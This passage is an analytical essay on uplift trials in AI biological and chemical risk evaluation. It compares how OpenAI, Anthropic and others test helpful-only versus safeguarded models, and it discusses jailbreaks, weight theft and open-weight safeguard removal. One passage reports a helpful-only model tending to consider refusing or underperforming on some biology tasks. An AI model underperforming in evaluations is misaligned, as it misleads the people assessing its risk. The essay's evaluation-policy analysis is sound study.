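|---|---|
| Pre-mitigation risk high or critical | OpenAI must harden security against theft of the model |
| Post-mitigation risk medium or below | OpenAI may release the model |
| Post-mitigation risk high or below | OpenAI may develop the model further |

A model rated high before mitigation and medium after it could therefore go on sale, but only with hardened security. Restricting access to trusted customers counted as a mitigation, so in principle the same model could get one post-mitigation rating for those customers and another for the public.

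OpenAI's sample scorecard included an uplift trial that compared people using GPT and a search engine with people using only a search engine, among PhD-level professionals and undergraduates. Running the trial on both versions of the model would have given results for the control group, the helpful-only model and the safeguarded model. But the GPT-4 trial that OpenAI published the following month tested only one version with each cohort, so it couldn't provide risk ratings both before and after safeguards for either cohort.

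OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the paired ratings with two reports. For the Capabilities Report, OpenAI tests "a version of the model that has a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and it says this may require a separate variant. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how effective the safeguards are and what risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

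OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels. In biology, a model now reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs safeguards before release.

The 2025 rules no longer call for the same evaluation with and without mitigations, so nothing in them corresponds to S. OpenAI instead judges the remaining risk from several kinds of evidence, such as how well the model resists workarounds, how quickly monitoring catches an abuser and how carefully the company vets its customers. This is probably more realistic, because an uplift trial can't capture monitoring or vetting, but it is harder for outsiders to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, calls the standard for safeguards "super vague" because OpenAI requires only that they "sufficiently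 minimize" the risk. The criticism is fair. OpenAI chose its own ratings under the old rules too, but readers could see whether the rating after mitigations was medium or below.

Human trials became optional under the 2025 framework. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend "deep dives", including laboratory studies with people, if it wants more evidence. This may be one reason OpenAI has relied so heavily on automated tests since its GPT-4o trial.

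Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026. The immediate problem was cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, in that field and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes evaluating "both models and safeguards at each stage", from research to public release, so the company still assesses the two separately.

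### Anthropic's reasons for testing without refusals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required staff to test "models without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training) that could obscure these capabilities". Anthropic required this because "we should assume that jailbreaks", or ways around a model's refusals, "and model weight theft are possibilities".

If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. So even a trial as small as the one with Claude Opus 4 could contribute to stricter protections.

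The safeguards were then assessed separately. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The word "consistently" allows for occasional success. Anthropic also had to show that it could find and fix workarounds quickly.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, is organised around Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, these reports assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and explain whether the benefits justify it. They must include evaluations of the models' capabilities, but the rules for these reports do not require the tested version to lack refusals. Anthropic has still continued to use helpful-only models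 in its trials.

The newer policy still covers both kinds of risk. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". The post-mitigation estimate helps assess the risk from product use, and the pre-mitigation estimate helps assess the risk from stolen weights.

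### Google DeepMind, the EU code and companies without human trials

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" for its models. When a model reaches one, the company considers both tighter security for the weights and safeguards on how people can use the model.

In the European Union, the relevant rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

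According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, that "minimize under-elicitation" and match both what potential attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Since refusals can hide a model's ability, the first requirement favours testing without them. The reference to expected use is a reason to test the product as well.

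Of the eight developers the Future of Life Institute compares, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published biological trials with human participants. Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do not seem to have published their own, although people used Google's Gemini models in two of the independent trials. xAI's model card for Grok 4 reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, which is evidence about its safeguards but not about what a person could achieve if those safeguards failed. OpenAI's more recent automated tests measure how well helpful-only models answer questions, but not what people could do with the answers.

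### One model, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity that Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, did not have. When Fable's extra classifiers blocked a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal by default but could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

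Anthropic judged the underlying model against two thresholds. The first, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company was unsure whether the model had crossed this threshold and treated it as though it had. The second, CB-2, covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of world-leading specialists to make new weapons. Anthropic decided the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

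The human evidence came from several small exercises:

- **Catastrophic biological scenario.** Five teams of three each had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced chatbot user. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic mentions no group without the model.
- **Chemical weapons.** Seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no scores.
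- **Crop protection.** Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with generalist biologists beat all three pairs with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest piece of evidence that the model might have reached CB-2. But if generalists and specialists had been equally likely to do well, generalists would still have taken the top two places 20% of the time. The exercise also had no group working without the model, which would have shown how large the specialists' usual advantage was.

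The first two exercises used an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic did not directly compare it with the finished model but expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version had some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It did not think this changed its conclusions, but even a "helpful-only" score may reflect some refusals. The crop exercise used the finished Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not expect refusals to lower the results.

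None of the chemical and biological risk evaluations used Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers and judges that its protections "significantly reduce the risks" from new weapons compared with releasing the model without them. This is a claim about H − S, but Anthropic had not measured S. The evidence for Fable's cybersecurity safeguards is better. Anthropic tested Fable on cyber tasks and found that it performed similarly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff, the UK AI Security Institute and bug bounty participants also tried to break the safeguards, and the company concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Its discussion of biological risk describes no similar attempt to break the new biology classifiers.

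Passing requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, also makes Fable's safeguards harder to assess. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.221 for human experts. On questions like these, the switch might therefore remove only the newer model's advantage over Opus 4.8. Anthropic's longer-standing classifiers still block some weapons-related requests on both models. But a tester who counts every switch to Opus 4.8 as a successful block will overestimate how much the safeguards reduce the help a user gets.

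Anthropic considered the remaining risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", and the risk from new ones low but higher than for any earlier model. It also thought a determined, sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Fable's classifiers can't prevent that, so the pre-mitigation estimate still matters after the company releases a safeguarded product.

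### The case for giving participants a helpful-only model

Theft is one of Anthropic's two stated reasons for testing models without safeguards. A developer worried about theft should find out how much the model helps experts as well as novices. The groups most able to steal a well-guarded model are states, which have their own biologists, so a trial with novices shows little about what a state would gain. But thieves can sell or publish what they steal, and novices could then use it.

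The other reason, which OpenAI shares, is that someone may find a workaround after the trial ends. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But a company that hosts its own model can block a workaround once it finds one and close the accounts of people who used it, so an attacker might have the unprotected model for only a few days. That may be long enough to get a written plan, which the company can't take back, but someone who needs advice throughout months of laboratory work is more likely to lose access before finishing.

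Developers can also change safeguards deliberately. Anthropic favoured broad coverage in Fable's first classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and promised to make them more precise. It loosened them after the release, which would have made a trial with the June version of Fable outdated, but not a trial with a helpful-only version. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to reassess a model if a significant change in how it offers the model makes an earlier report inapplicable.

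When a company changes a filter, it has to retest only the safeguards if it has a recent helpful-only result. Helpful-only results also go out of date, because people get better at using chatbots and developers build new tools around them.

A helpful-only model can also give a cautious upper estimate of risk, which is how Wallace and colleagues used one in their work on open weights. This makes sense when missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm. The main objection is that false alarms also do harm, because scientists lose a useful tool if a high estimate leads a company to block most biology research. But a high estimate only shows that a model needs safeguards, not how broad they should be. The company should decide that by considering which answers would help attackers most and which ones scientists need.

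### The case for giving participants the safeguarded model

Most attackers would use the publicly available version of a model, so a trial with that version is more realistic. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several such models, as an attacker would have. The best objection is that participants may not respond to refusals as attackers would, but their behaviour is still better evidence than a developer's guess about how people respond.

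The safeguarded version is also the one the developer is deciding whether to release. OpenAI's 2023 rules tied release to the post-mitigation rating for this reason, and Anthropic's Risk Reports now assess the risk that remains after mitigation. A company can act directly on the result, as Amazon did when it strengthened the filters on Nova 2.0 Lite. But a null result can support only releasing that version, not relaxing security or loosening the filters.

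Another argument is that participants should learn as little as possible about making weapons. OpenAI gave this as a reason for not giving students access to its research-only GPT-4. But refusals don't reliably protect participants, because some will get past them and those in the control arm can learn dangerous things from the scientific literature. A harmless stand-in task, like the one used in Active Site's laboratory, protects everyone better.

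A harmless task can't show how well safeguards work, because a model has little reason to refuse it. To measure the effect of safeguards, the organisers need a task that the safeguards are meant to block, so some participants will get sensitive answers. Vetting and secure premises reduce the danger, but they raise the cost and can make the participants less like the people the trial is meant to represent.

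The most practical argument for testing the public version is that outside researchers can often use it without special access, as Zhang and colleagues apparently did. Developers can reply that they share other versions too. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic says it has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could also give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, secure access and monitoring, provided the same level of assurance. An outside team planning an uplift trial could offer such controls.

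The developer still chooses who gets access, when and for how long. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing of capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". A trial with a hundred participants also needs much more access than a few specialists testing a model before launch. A researcher who needs a company's permission for the next study has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

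Outside review of a company's evidence can partly substitute for repeating its trials. Anthropic says that the people who review its Risk Reports should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, and that they will see versions with few or no redactions. These reviewers can find weak reasoning or missing evidence, but reading about a trial does not enable them to repeat it.

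### Combining a helpful-only trial with a test of the safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's current framework both divide the work roughly this way. The company first estimates what the model can do without refusals. If those capabilities are dangerous, it tests the safeguards separately and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the first step is a helpful-only uplift trial, its participants provide H and C, and the safeguard tests help the company estimate S.

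Safeguard tests don't measure uplift. Blocking 99% of dangerous requests in a test doesn't necessarily remove 99% of the help a model gives. If a plan depends on one difficult step, the answers that get through could include the one that matters most. But blocking the answer to that step could make the rest of the model's advice useless.

Another problem is that the people who get past the safeguards may also be the people who gain the most from the model. Suppose half of all attackers are unskilled. They have a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and would gain 10 percentage points if they did. The other half are skilled, with a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards and a gain of 40 points. On average, attackers have a 30% chance and would gain 25 points, so a developer that multiplies the averages gets

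0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points

But each group has its own gain, so the correct average is

0.5 × (0.10 × 10) + 0.5 × (0.50 × 40) = 10.5 points

The shortcut underestimates uplift by 3 points, more than a quarter of the total. The developer can avoid this by testing the safeguards with people of different skill levels and combining each group's chance of getting past them with the uplift for similar people in the helpful-only trial.

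The combination also covers only access through the product. Tests of a product's filters can't show how likely someone is to steal the weights, or whether a vetted customer will misuse a version with fewer safeguards. The company needs separate evidence about its security and its vetting.

Finally, confidence in the safeguards can make the first half of the assessment less thorough. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary mitigations in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing" for its overall conclusion. This saves effort on a model that will have strong protections either way, but the company will need a detailed estimate if it later wants to loosen those protections.

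### When users can remove the safeguards

The combination mostly fails for models with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor those users or fix their copies. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that if a company releases a model's weights, it may be "difficult or impossible" for the safeguards to pass the required tests.

For an attacker who removes the safeguards, or downloads a version with them already removed, S is about the same as H, so the pre-mitigation estimate must also inform the release decision. Testing an ordinary helpful-only model may still underestimate the risk, because users can train the model in biology as well as remove its refusals. OpenAI says its tests should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights.

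Some protections stay with the weights. In 2023, OpenAI listed removing material from the training data as a possible mitigation. If a model never learned something, it can't reveal it just because it has stopped refusing. Users may still be able to teach it the missing material or give it the relevant documents, so a trial of such a model should let the AI arm use the tools and documents that an attacker could realistically add.

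A developer might argue that its release adds little risk because similar open models already exist. OpenAI allows for a version of this argument in its 2025 framework. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other company's.

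Testing that argument requires a different control arm. Suppose 20% of people succeed with only the internet, 45% with the best existing open model and 50% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 30 points over the internet but only 5 points over what people can already download. The 5-point figure measures what this one release adds, but a company that looks only at that figure could approve a long series of small increases. The 30-point figure shows how much help would be freely available after the release.

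With open weights, outside researchers can make or download a version without refusals and test it without the developer's permission. This made Gopal and colleagues' exercise with Llama 2 possible. The model also stays the same even if a trial lasts for months. But if a trial reveals a serious danger after the release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.
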